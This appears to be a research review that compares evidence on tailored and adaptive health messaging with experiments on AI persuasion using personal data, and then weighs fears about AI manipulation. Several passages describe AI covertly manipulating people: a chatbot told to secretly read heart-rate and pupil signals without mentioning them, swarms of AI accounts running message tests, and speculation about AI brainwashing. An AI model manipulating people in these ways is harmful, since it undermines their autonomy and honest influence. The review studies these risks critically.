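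*Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (Hao, Goetze and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of people who had a long-term illness or were at risk of one, and reports the two kinds of comparison separately. Tailored messages had an effect of 0.29 (0.12 to 0.46) compared with no messages. Compared with generic messages, which is the only one of the two comparisons that estimates what tailoring adds, the effect was 0.16 (0.07 to 0.25).

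| Meta-analysis | Against nothing or a waiting list | Against generic or other help | Against a mix of controls | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions (JITAI)* | 1.65 | 0.89 | – | 0.79 |
| *Using a complexity science approach to evaluate the effectiveness* | – | – | – | 0.77 |
| Von Lützow and colleagues | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| *Does tailoring matter?* | – | – | 0.15 | – |
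| Hao and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.16 | – | – |

### Comparison groups

Part of the gap comes from the choice of comparison group. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* counted how often tailored messages led to significantly more activity. They did so in all six studies that gave the control group no messages about activity, but in only one of the six that gave it generic messages. This count is crude, because small studies often miss real differences, and three of the five studies that found no significant advantage over generic messages still leaned towards tailoring.

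The same pattern appears for computer programs in general. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* cites a meta-analysis by Rooke and colleagues in which programs to reduce smoking and drinking had an effect of 0.22 compared with a placebo and 0.10 compared with an active alternative.

Most of these comparisons only set figures side by side, and the figures could differ for other reasons. *Does tailoring matter?* tested the explanation and found that the type of comparison significantly changed the effect. Von Lützow and colleagues also tested it, and state in their summary that the choice of control group significantly influences effect sizes, but their test found no significant difference between the four types of control (p = .80). The effect was significant only against alternative treatments, which is much weaker evidence than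 a significant difference between the control types.

The comparison group can't explain the 0.89 in the 2019 review, because that figure already comes from a comparison with other treatments.

### Before-and-after designs

All the studies behind the 0.77 compared people before and after the program, so the figure may include improvement that would have happened anyway. In PEARL, even the group that got no messages walked more in the first month than before the trial.

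The review by von Lützow and colleagues found an effect of 0.15 compared with control groups, but 0.65 when the researchers compared treated people at follow-up, one to six months later, with the same people at the start. They interpret the 0.65 as a lasting benefit of the programs. The 0.65 is close to the before-and-after figures in the other two reviews, 0.77 and 0.79, so the three reviews' findings differ much less than their headline figures do.

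In the StayWell trial, depression scores fell by about a quarter overall, with no significant difference between people who got tips and people who didn't. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for anxiety, which fell by 24%. If the trial had included only the group with the learning algorithm, the algorithm would probably have got the credit for these improvements.

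Comparing people who open messages with people who don't is just as misleading, because active people open more messages about exercise. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sent personalized nudges to 84,764 users of Healthy 365, a Singaporean health app. Users who opened at least three nudges in 12 weeks walked 78% more than users who opened none, but nudged users as a whole walked only 6% more than a control group that received no nudges.

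### Small samples and missing studies

The 2023 review covered 592 participants, or about 28 per effect. In a trial with 28 people split into two equal groups, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches nearly 0.8 standard deviations. If journals published only the significant results of such trials, the published effects would average more than 0.8 even if the true effect were 0.15.

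The results that Hao and colleagues pooled fit this explanation. In the three largest comparisons of tailored with generic messages, each with about 700 to 900 people, the effects were 0.11, 0.04 and 0.03. Weighted as in the review, these three average 0.06 and the other six average 0.24. Another possible reason for the difference is that the larger trials tested weaker programs.

Hao and colleagues ran several tests for missing studies. One found signs that small studies reported larger effects, both against generic messages (p = .02) and against no messages (p = .05), but another found no such signs. Filling in estimates for the studies that seemed to be missing gave corrected effects of 0.14 and 0.23. The paper lists 0.14 as the effect against no messages, but the two labels are probably swapped, because otherwise the correction would have raised the effect of tailoring over generic messages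 from 0.16 to 0.23. If they are swapped, that effect falls only to 0.14.

For just-in-time programs, selective publication is mostly inferred. The two reviews with the largest effects describe their results as robust. Von Lützow and colleagues saw no clear asymmetry in their data, although they left out unpublished work.

But the largest figures, from the 2019 review, look odd. People in just-in-time programs improved by 0.79 standard deviations and ended up 1.65 ahead of people on waiting lists. If both figures described the same programs, people on the waiting lists would have got worse by 0.86 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. The first figure is an average of 13 studies and the second is an average of a different set of 9, which a few extreme results could easily distort.

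### Self-report

People who have had months of advice about exercise may exaggerate how much they do. Hao and colleagues found that tailoring, compared with generic messages, had an effect of 0.20 in studies that relied on questionnaires and 0.12 in studies that used devices such as pedometers. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = .40). Exaggerated self-reports also can't explain the 0.77 in the 2023 review, which accepted only objective measurements.

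### Crediting the whole program to its adaptive part

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, reviewed 37 studies. Only four of the 18 ordinary randomized trials reported step counts fully enough to pool, and together they gave a gain of 534 steps a day (−79 to 1,147). The four results were very different:

- +1,327 steps in a trial with 39 older adults, whose control group got an educational video.
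- +489 steps in myBPmyLife, whose control group got a tracker and a blood pressure monitor.
- +371 steps among 280 young cancer survivors, whose control group got a tracker, a scale and a website.
- −202 steps among 176 adults of low socioeconomic status, whose control group got an app that only counted steps.

Each figure is the effect of a whole program. In myBPmyLife, the immediate response to the messages can explain almost none of the gain. Yang and colleagues list results from this one trial as two studies, one of the whole program and one of its messages, with one supporting just-in-time programs and the other not. In 14 of the 37 studies, people such as coaches provided some or all of the support.

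Yang and colleagues observe that gains looked smaller or even negative when the control group had a simple digital tool. They did not test this statistically, and the pattern comes mainly from the trial with the step-counting app. In the trial with cancer survivors, the control group also had digital tools, but the adaptive program still did better.

The mental health review has a similar problem. Von Lützow and colleagues classified only 8 of their 23 programs as adapting to the user's current state, and the rest used simpler rules, such as sending exercises at fixed times. Even the 0.15 therefore does not estimate what adapting adds. None of these reviews separated the adaptive part of a program from the rest of it, so the size of this distortion is unknown. It is probably still one of the main reasons for the gap, along with before-and-after designs and small samples.

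### The trials on a common scale

The table converts results from individual trials into steps per day. For HeartSteps and the myBPmyLife messages, this means multiplying the effect of one message by the number sent per day, assuming that people don't walk less later to compensate.

| Trial and comparison | What it measures | Steps per day | Share of daily steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, suggestion vs. none | Any message | 35 × 2.4 = 84 | 1–2% |
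| myBPmyLife, activity message vs. none | Any message | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.03% |
| PEARL, random messages vs. none, month 1 | Any message | 78 | 78 / 5,618 = 1.4% |
| PEARL, learned vs. random, month 1 | Adapting message and time | 218 | 218 / 5,618 = 3.9% |
| PEARL, learned vs. random, month 2 | Adapting message and time | 147 | 147 / 5,618 = 2.6% |
| DIAMANTE, learned vs. random, week 24 | Adapting message and time, plus extra texts | 3.3 × 168 = 554 | 554 / 3,221 = 17% |
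| *NudgeRank*, personalized nudges vs. none | Any message | 3,088 − 2,909 = 179 | 6.2% |
| myBPmyLife, whole program vs. devices only | Whole program | 489 | 489 / 7,408 = 6.6% |

The PEARL percentages are relative to step counts before the trial. The random group walked about 6,130 steps a day in the first month, and 218 steps is 3.6% of that.

Percentage increases in step counts aren't directly comparable when they cover different periods. A HeartSteps suggestion raised step counts by 14%, but that is a share of the 253 steps people took in half an hour. PEARL's 3.9% increase is a share of a whole day's steps. Over a day, PEARL added more than twice as many steps as HeartSteps.

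To compare PEARL with the meta-analyses, we need to express its effects in standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 2,000 steps, PEARL's gain over random messages is 218 / 2,000 = 0.11 in the first month and 147 / 2,000 = 0.07 in the second. But PEARL's confidence intervals imply that people's changes in daily steps had a standard deviation of about 2,450, which would make the effects 0.09 and 0.06.

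The *NudgeRank* result needs some caution despite the very large sample. The system sent 1.12 million nudges, or about 13 per person over 12 weeks, and people opened 13% of them. For the nudges to produce 179 extra steps a day over that period, each would have had to add more than 1,100 steps on average. Either the nudges had effects that lasted for days, which the other trials give little reason to expect, or the two groups differed in some other way.

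### A realistic range for added value

There is too little evidence on timing alone to estimate the size of its effect. One trial listed by Yang and colleagues compared an exercise app that adapted its reminders with a version that sent them at random times. It had at most 30 participants and found no significant difference in walking and running. In another study, 58 office workers broke up their sitting 53% of the time with messages that took account of their situation and 20% of the time with static ones. The difference is large, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions.

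In PEARL, changing both the message and the time added about 0.1 standard deviations, so timing alone probably added no more than that. But the algorithm chose only between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., and a program that could detect a good moment as it happened might add more.

For personalization alone, a plausible range is 0 to 0.15 standard deviations. The upper end is based on Hao and colleagues' estimate of 0.16 over generic messages. That estimate is more likely too high than too low, because many of the tailored programs also included goals and feedback on progress, and the largest trials averaged only 0.06. For short messages, the lower half of the range is more likely. PEARL's survey-based messages beat random ones by only 12 steps a day in the second month, with an interval from −148 to 172, or about −0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* describes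 a trial by Hébert and colleagues in which similar shares of smokers quit with tailored messages, untailored messages and usual care.

Timing and personalization together, chosen by an algorithm that keeps learning, also plausibly add about 0 to 0.15 standard deviations, or up to 300 steps a day for people like those in PEARL. DIAMANTE's estimate is far above this range, but its groups started at different levels and got different numbers of texts. Subtracting one range from the other wouldn't show how much timing adds, because the two ranges come from different kinds of program.

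Fresh data may matter more than a detailed initial profile. In *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change*, Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010) reviewed 88 programs and found that those that kept updating their tailoring did better over time than those that relied on a single assessment. Programs that update also stay in touch with people, so the continued contact may be the cause rather than the updating. PEARL's results also suggest that fresh data matters more, since its learned messages did better than the survey-based ones in the first month.

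A gain of 0.1 is small in absolute terms but can be large relative to the effect of a generic message. Hao and colleagues report an effect of 0.29 for tailored messages compared with none, and 0.16 compared with generic ones. The difference suggests that generic messages add about 0.13 over none, so tailoring may roughly double the effect. In PEARL's first month, adapting the messages added more than sending random ones did. Both ratios are very uncertain, but they are evidence against the idea that nearly all of the effect comes from sending any message at all.

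## How much does personalization add when an AI does the persuading?

In the largest experiment so far, giving an AI personal data about the people it was talking to raised its average effect from 8.5 to about 8.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Smaller experiments have found gains ranging from none to large. Much of this variation arises because the experiments compared personalization with different things.

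### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025 and reports three experiments with British adults. It is the study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as having nearly 77,000 participants. That figure counts people once for each time they took part, and the number of different people was 42,357.

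Each participant rated their agreement with statements on one of 707 political issues and explained their view in writing. They then chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. A model's effect is the difference in final ratings between the people who talked to it and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

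The researchers personalized the models in three ways:

- Prompting: the model's instructions included the person's first rating and written explanation.
- Fine-tuning: the researchers trained models further on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal data. Besides the rating and explanation, this covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the person.
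- Reward modelling: a second model learned to predict how far a reply would move someone. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. In about half of the conversations, the second model could also see the personal data.

With all three methods pooled, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or 5% of the effect without personalization. The published standard errors imply that final ratings had a standard deviation of about 16 points among people with the same first rating, so the gain is about 0.03 standard deviations. That is near the bottom of the 0 to 0.15 range that seems realistic for personalized health messages.

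None of the 11 separate estimates behind this average is large, with a range of −0.20 to 0.94 points. Personalization didn't consistently add more when a reward model chose the replies. It did in the second experiment, where personalizing open models added about 0.9 points with a reward model and 0.25 points or less without one. That would make sense, since personal data is more useful to a system that has several replies to choose from. But in the third experiment, which used only commercial models, personalization added less with a reward model (0.35 points) than without one (0.77 points).

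There is also little sign that better models benefit more from personal data. With Hackenburg and colleagues' weighting, the estimated gain from personalization is 0.48 points for models fully trained by their developers and 0.35 points for open models the team tuned itself, a difference that could easily be chance. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so the result is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

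In the first month of PEARL, one of the health trials, adapting the messages seemed to add more than sending random ones did, whereas here a conversation without personal data had 20 times the effect of adding the data. One reason is that a long conversation has a far larger effect than a notification. Another is that a chatbot without personal data still reads every reply and can answer the person's actual objections. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a file on someone adds to what they reveal as they talk.

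### Listening or supplying facts

Talking with a model persuaded people more than reading a message from it, at least at first. People who read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, and people who talked with it moved by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. Some of the difference could come from the model adapting to the person, but a conversation also lets the model make many more arguments.

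The results for different instructions support the second explanation. Each model got one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, scoring 2.3 points higher than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that adapt to the listener did worse than the bare instruction. Drawing out the person's views before arguing scored 1.5 points lower, and appealing to the person's own moral values scored 0.8 points lower.

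Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, the personal data added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their results as supporting theories that people differ only a little in how they respond to a given message. If those theories are right, personalization can add little, however much personal data a model has.

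### Personalization beside prompting and post-training

According to the study's abstract, personalization had a small effect, while post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on a large body of text. The table compares the main results.

| What changed | Gain in points | Effect without it | Relative gain |
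|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to a small open model | 3.0 | 5.9 | 51% |
| Reward model added to open models, average | 2.3 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Reward model added to commercial models, average | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) | 9.8 | 6% |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | 3.5 (2.9 to 4.1) | 8.8 | 40% |
| Instruction to use facts instead of the bare instruction | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) | 8.3 | 27% |
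| Personal data, average | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 8.5 | 5% |

The 51% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was already a fairly weak persuader. On commercial models, the same method added 0.63 points, and the interval around that figure contains the whole interval for personalization. So the contrast in the abstract is partly between the best result for one method and the average result for another. With a strong commercial model, adding a reward model of this kind would have increased persuasion about as much as adding personal data.

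GPT-4o provides stronger evidence for the effect of post-training. Its August 2024 and March 2025 versions are probably the same size, but their persuasive effects differed by 3.5 points, eight times the gain from personalization. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between them. The evidence for prompting is also solid, and a better prompt needs no personal data and costs almost nothing.

The researchers also used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, training, instructions and personalization. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Judging by its effect when measured separately, personalization can account for only a small part of the difference.

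### One month later

Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants for their opinions again after a month. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, the effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points, and in another from 9.0 to 3.8. So 36% and 42% of the effect remained, which is a lot for a nine-minute conversation.

The effect of the 200-word message lasted at least as well as the conversation's. It fell from 6.1 to 3.0 points after a month, which left it almost level with the conversation. Whatever advantage the conversation gained by responding to the person had apparently mostly gone by then, though the estimate is imprecise and the true difference could be a point or two in either direction.

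The follow-up did not compare personalized with unpersonalized conversations. If the gain from personal data fades as fast as the rest of the effect, less than 0.2 points would remain after a month.

### Beating a human is a different test

In the best-known study on the other side, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 demographic data about the people it was debating. GPT-4 with this data was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two thirds of trials, according to the summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025).

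When a model with personal data beats humans in debates, its win rate reflects both its skill in arguing and whatever the data adds. Suppose the model already won 60% of its debates without the data. The data would then need to add only about seven percentage points to bring it to two thirds, but someone who saw only the final figure might credit the data with the model's whole advantage over humans.

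Salvi and colleagues also ran debates in which GPT-4 had no personal data, so their experiment could in principle separate the effect of personalization from the effect of the AI itself. But each of their comparisons with humans involved only about 300 people. With 300 people split equally into two groups, a difference must reach about 0.23 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is well above the realistic range. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would usually not be statistically significant in an experiment of that size.

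*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and human persuaders did about equally well on average, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (−0.05 to 0.09). Only the debate study used personalization.

That count understates the amount of research. The review's search ended in May 2025, and it included only direct comparisons between AI and humans. Experiments comparing a model given personal data with the same model without it would not qualify, although they are a cleaner test of personalization.

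Experiments of this cleaner kind have mostly found that personalization adds little. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no clear benefit from tailoring political messages to their readers. Meguellati and colleagues also mention a comparison of GPT-4 with professional political campaigners, in which matching messages to the audience brought only limited gains.

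Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes two further experiments, which Argyle and colleagues published in 2025 as *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Nearly 3,700 American adults gave their views on immigration or on what schools should teach, and an AI then argued against them in one of four ways:

- a single generic paragraph, which the model wrote under instructions to make the strongest possible case;
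- a paragraph that the model wrote using all the demographic data from the survey;
- a debate of six turns;
- an interview of six or so questions and answers, in the style of a therapist who helps clients find their own reasons to change.

All four approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the personalized paragraph nor the conversations did better than the generic paragraph, and the interview was often the least effective.

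This conflicts with the finding that talking to GPT-4o is more persuasive than reading its messages. One likely reason is that Argyle and colleagues kept the content constant. They analysed the texts and found the same core arguments in all four groups, so the chatbots could not gain an advantage by supplying more facts. The experiments therefore tested whether it helps to present the same case differently to different people, but not whether it helps to choose a different case for each person.

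### Generic messages and mismatched ones

Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. Across four studies, messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles did better than messages that weren't personalized. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, list this among the studies in which people perceived personalized content as more persuasive. Perceived persuasiveness is a less direct measure of persuasion than a change of opinion.

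Another problem in this research is the choice of comparison message. Meguellati and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one-line advertisements for an invented phone. One was for people high in openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas, and the other for people high in neuroticism. Four hundred people each rated one advertisement, written by either GPT-3.5 or a human, and then took a personality test.

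People high in openness rated the phone in the AI's openness advertisement 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from other people (p = .02). They were also more interested in buying the phone and learning more about it. The neuroticism advertisement seemed to do slightly worse with its intended audience, though the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment had no generic advertisement, and the "matched" and "unmatched" ratings come from different people reading the same text. People who like new things may rate any advertisement for a new phone higher, and anxious people may rate any advertisement lower. Both results could therefore have appeared even if the wording had no effect.

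In the same paper, the AI did better against humans when it had no personal data. In a side-by-side test, people chose its personality-based text 51% of the time. In a second experiment, with 800 people, 59% preferred the AI's advertisements, which relied on general principles such as expert endorsement. This shows that an AI can beat human advertising without knowing anything about the audience. It doesn't show that personalization hurts, because the second experiment also used newer models and added pictures.

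Caffier and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Every participant saw six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three by GPT-4.5 and three by humans, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was falsely personalized. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might get a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

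In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones. Falsely personalized posts received 3.8 percentage points less of the money people gave away than correctly personalized ones (0.3 to 7.3). In the second experiment, the average correctly personalized post received 13.7% of the bonus, nearly a quarter more than the 11.1% for a generic post. A falsely personalized post received 11.0%, about the same as a generic one. The standardized gain from correct personalization over a generic post was 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21), which is within the range from the health trials.

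It is unclear how much of this gain came from the AI. The figure pools posts by humans and by GPT-4.5, and the AI's posts were the same in both experiments. Only the participants and the human writers changed. In the first experiment, the human writers had academic training in behavioural science and wrote for many kinds of reader. In the second, they were members of the public who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. Caffier and colleagues suggest that this closer fit between writers and readers explains the better result. The statistical test found no difference between humans and AI in the gain from personalization, but it could easily have missed one.

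The design may also exaggerate the practical value of personalization. All six posts appeared on one page and competed for the same ten cents, so a better post could raise more money just by drawing it away from the others. The experiment therefore can't show whether personalization makes people give more in total, which is what a charity would want to know.

The measured benefit of personalization depends on the comparison message. In the second experiment, people rated the AI's posts for persuasiveness on a seven-point scale. Personalized posts averaged 4.93, generic posts 4.94 and falsely personalized posts 4.55. Personalized posts therefore scored 0.38 points higher than falsely personalized ones but no higher than generic ones, so the whole gap came from false personalization making posts less persuasive.

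False personalization made no clear difference to the ratings of posts written by humans. Perhaps the AI followed its instructions about the audience more closely than the humans did, which made its mistakes easier to notice. An AI that guesses who it is talking to would then have little to gain from a right guess and more to lose from a wrong one.

### Adapting to hidden bodily signals

A person's state changes during a conversation, while their age and politics hardly do. Wei, Qu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it can secretly track signs of that state (*Sensed but Not Told*, 2026). Their study is the closest AI counterpart to the health programs that respond to stress or low mood.

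Twenty-four people, recruited through a university, wore a virtual reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen themselves. In two conversations, after every turn, the model received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied, along with their resting averages. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it got neither the data nor these instructions.

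The participants didn't know about the sensing during the first two conversations. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had two more conversations, one with sensing on and one with it off.

While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra opinion shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

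A shift of 0.57 points would be more than 9 points on a 100-point scale, over 20 times the gain from personal data in the British experiments. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from about 1 to 18 points on that scale. As with other significant results from very small samples, the true effect is probably much smaller.

The more serious problem is that the model was given the signals and the instructions together. Before the main experiment, Wei and colleagues asked four researchers to judge whether sample replies adapted to the person's emotions. They saw adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the signals and the instructions, in 15% when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only the signals. So the model used the signals when told to. But nobody checked whether it read people's emotions correctly, and a model given an invented heart rate might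 have adapted just as visibly and persuaded just as well. Ruling that out would require another condition with the same instructions but someone else's signals.

A simpler possible explanation is that the package worked mainly by making the chatbot assert more and ask less. In the logs, 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% without it. If this is right, a developer could get the same benefit from one line in the prompt, with no sensors. Differences between prompts also changed the results by several points in the British experiments, where the strategy that began by getting people to talk did badly.

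The experiment also didn't test timing as the health trials did. The chatbot used the signals to change what it said, but it always spoke when its turn came, whereas a program like Sense2Stop decides whether a given minute is a good time to send a message. The AI equivalent would be a chatbot that waits until someone is tired or upset before raising a subject, and none of these experiments tried that.

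### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each experiment gave the model and what the resulting "gain" refers to.

| Experiment | Personal data | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | First rating and explanation, sometimes nine further facts | Same models without the data | Agreement, 0 to 100 | +0.43 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics | One strong generic message | Political attitudes | No gain |
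| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics | Human debaters | Attitudes after a debate | AI ahead in about two thirds of trials |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic posts | Share of a ten-cent bonus | +2.6 percentage points |
| Meguellati and colleagues, openness | One personality trait | Other people's ratings of the same advertisement | Product rating, 1 to 5 | +0.43 points |
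| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Same model without the data or the instructions | Agreement, 1 to 7 | +0.57 points |

The strength of the generic message explains part of the pattern. Argyle and colleagues asked their model for the best case it could make, and the models in the British experiments were told to be as persuasive as possible. Personal data can improve on messages like these only when someone differs enough from other people to need a different argument. A bland generic message leaves more room for improvement, but some of that improvement would come from better writing rather than personalization.

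It is less clear whether the kind of data matters. Most of these models had a few demographic facts, which are weak predictors of what will convince a particular person. In the first British experiment, the model had the person's own explanation of their view, which is much better data, but the gain was still no more than about 0.6 points. None of the models had months of someone's private messages, as a companion app does, or any record of which arguments had worked on that person before, so the experiments can't rule out a larger gain from that kind of data.

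The results also depend on which outcome is measured, because people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds or behavior. In the donation experiments, the correlation between how persuasive people found a post and how much they gave to its charity was only .34 in one and .38 in the other. In the headset experiment, the advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points once people knew about the sensing, but there was no clear change in how far their opinions moved. One participant called the chatbot's points "quite valid" but kept the same opinion. Knowing about the sensing may have made people more critical of the chatbot without making them harder to influence. However, they always learned of it halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also have lowered the ratings.

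## Which fears about AI manipulation do the health trials speak to?

*The Manipulation Problem* (2023), by Louis Rosenberg of the company Unanimous AI, describes a chatbot that tries to influence someone, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. Rosenberg compares it to a thermostat, which measures the temperature and adjusts the heat to reach a target. The chatbot could start from a profile of the person's interests and values, and read reactions from their words, tone of voice, face and even pupils. It could also record which arguments work on each person and improve from one conversation to the next. Rosenberg suggests that such chatbots would target people much more precisely than current social media campaigns do.

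In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), Rosenberg also warns about timing. Augmented-reality glasses could show promotions made for "specific people at specific times and places". They might show a sports fan a passer-by in their team's shirt advertising a bar a few blocks ahead, while showing other people on the street something else. This resembles a just-in-time adaptive intervention, except that it serves a sponsor's goal.

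Rosenberg predicted in VentureBeat's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you*, written after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, that AI agents would become a new, adaptive form of targeted media within the year. He was partly right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many companies are starting to put sponsored content in AI chats or use AI sales agents, but there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than what humans produce.

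In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei goes further, arguing that much more powerful models, embedded in people's lives for months or years, could probably brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology. He cites "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs of how strongly even current models affect some people, but he doesn't estimate how much the knowledge models gain about a person over that time would add to their influence.

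In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) worry about groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate and adapt to responses. Such a swarm might run "millions of micro-A/B tests", each comparing two versions of a message, and spread the winners. This prediction is mostly about finding better messages for everyone, or for a whole community, which requires little data on individuals.

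The number of people limits how much a swarm could learn this way. Suppose 10% of people make some choice after one message and 10.5% after another. A test would need about 58,000 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 10% click on one message and 15% on the other, about 700 people per message would be enough. A swarm could therefore run many more tests on clicks than on choices, and would mostly learn what gets clicks. In the health trials, messages changed engagement more than behaviour.

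| Predicted source of power | Who predicts it | Closest health trials | How well they test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting within a conversation | Rosenberg | None | Not at all, because the messages were one-way |
| Choosing the right time and place | Rosenberg | HeartSteps, StayWell, PEARL | Fairly directly, for everyday behaviour |
| Learning about a person over time | Rosenberg, Amodei | PEARL (60 days), DIAMANTE (24 weeks) | Partly, with few kinds of message |
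| Testing messages on many people | Schroeder and colleagues | PEARL | Partly, because its algorithm also learned across people |

The health trials do not test the mechanism at the centre of Rosenberg's argument. The experiment with hidden heart-rate and pupil sensing came closest, but it also varied the instructions, so the effect of the sensing can't be separated from theirs. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) also describes the idea that chatbots' tighter feedback loop makes a difference as a hypothesis that has not been demonstrated.

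*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the second experiment, persuasion raised signing by an average of 19.7 percentage points compared with the control group. The best single strategy, getting people to plan how they would act, raised it by 21.2 points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among techniques during the conversation, raised it by 23.7. The 2.5-point difference may come from adjusting tactics along the way, but it could easily be chance, and having more techniques available may have helped even if the model didn't respond to people's reactions.

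### Did willing volunteers inflate the results?

A manipulator's targets would often resist more than the volunteers in the health trials did. They would also hear opposing views and have something to lose by changing their minds.

In the petition experiments, the effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't. Sending a walking suggestion to someone who wants to walk more is like asking a supporter to sign. This suggests that the health trials are better evidence about an AI that gets sympathetic people to vote, donate or buy than about one that changes opponents' minds.

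But willingness has a clearer effect on how many messages people act on than on how much timing and personalization add. Suppose that willing people act on 20 in every 100 generic messages and 22 in every 100 personalized ones, while unwilling people act on 1 and 2. Personalization adds two actions among the willing and only one among the unwilling, but that one doubles the unwilling group's response, while the two raise the willing group's by a tenth. Unwilling people may also ignore every version, in which case personalization adds nothing for them. The health trials enrolled too few unwilling people to show which is right.

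### Did short messages and small libraries hide AI's advantage?

Unlike a notification, a chatbot can answer objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. AI was also better at getting people to give real money to charity. But these results measure AI's overall persuasiveness and don't show how much of it depends on knowing the person.

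The trials also used small libraries of messages, whereas a language model can write a new message for every person. To give a rough sense of how much that could add, the table extends the earlier example of choosing among equally good messages to larger libraries, again assuming that the difference between any two messages' effects varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.05.

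| Messages to choose from | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain if predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with true effects | Gain at a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.115 | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.172 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

Making the library a hundred times larger only doubles the gain, because the best message improves slowly as more are added. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the gain slightly more. If Amodei is right about an agent that knows someone for years, it would mainly be because the agent could make much better predictions. PEARL's body weights, step counts and survey answers are little help in estimating how good those predictions could get. The effects of long conversations may also vary far more between people than those of notifications. If they vary five times as much, every number in the table would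 be five times as large.

Signing a petition takes only a name, an email address and a few clicks, which is much less effort than going for a walk. That may be one reason a seven-minute conversation had such a large effect on signing.

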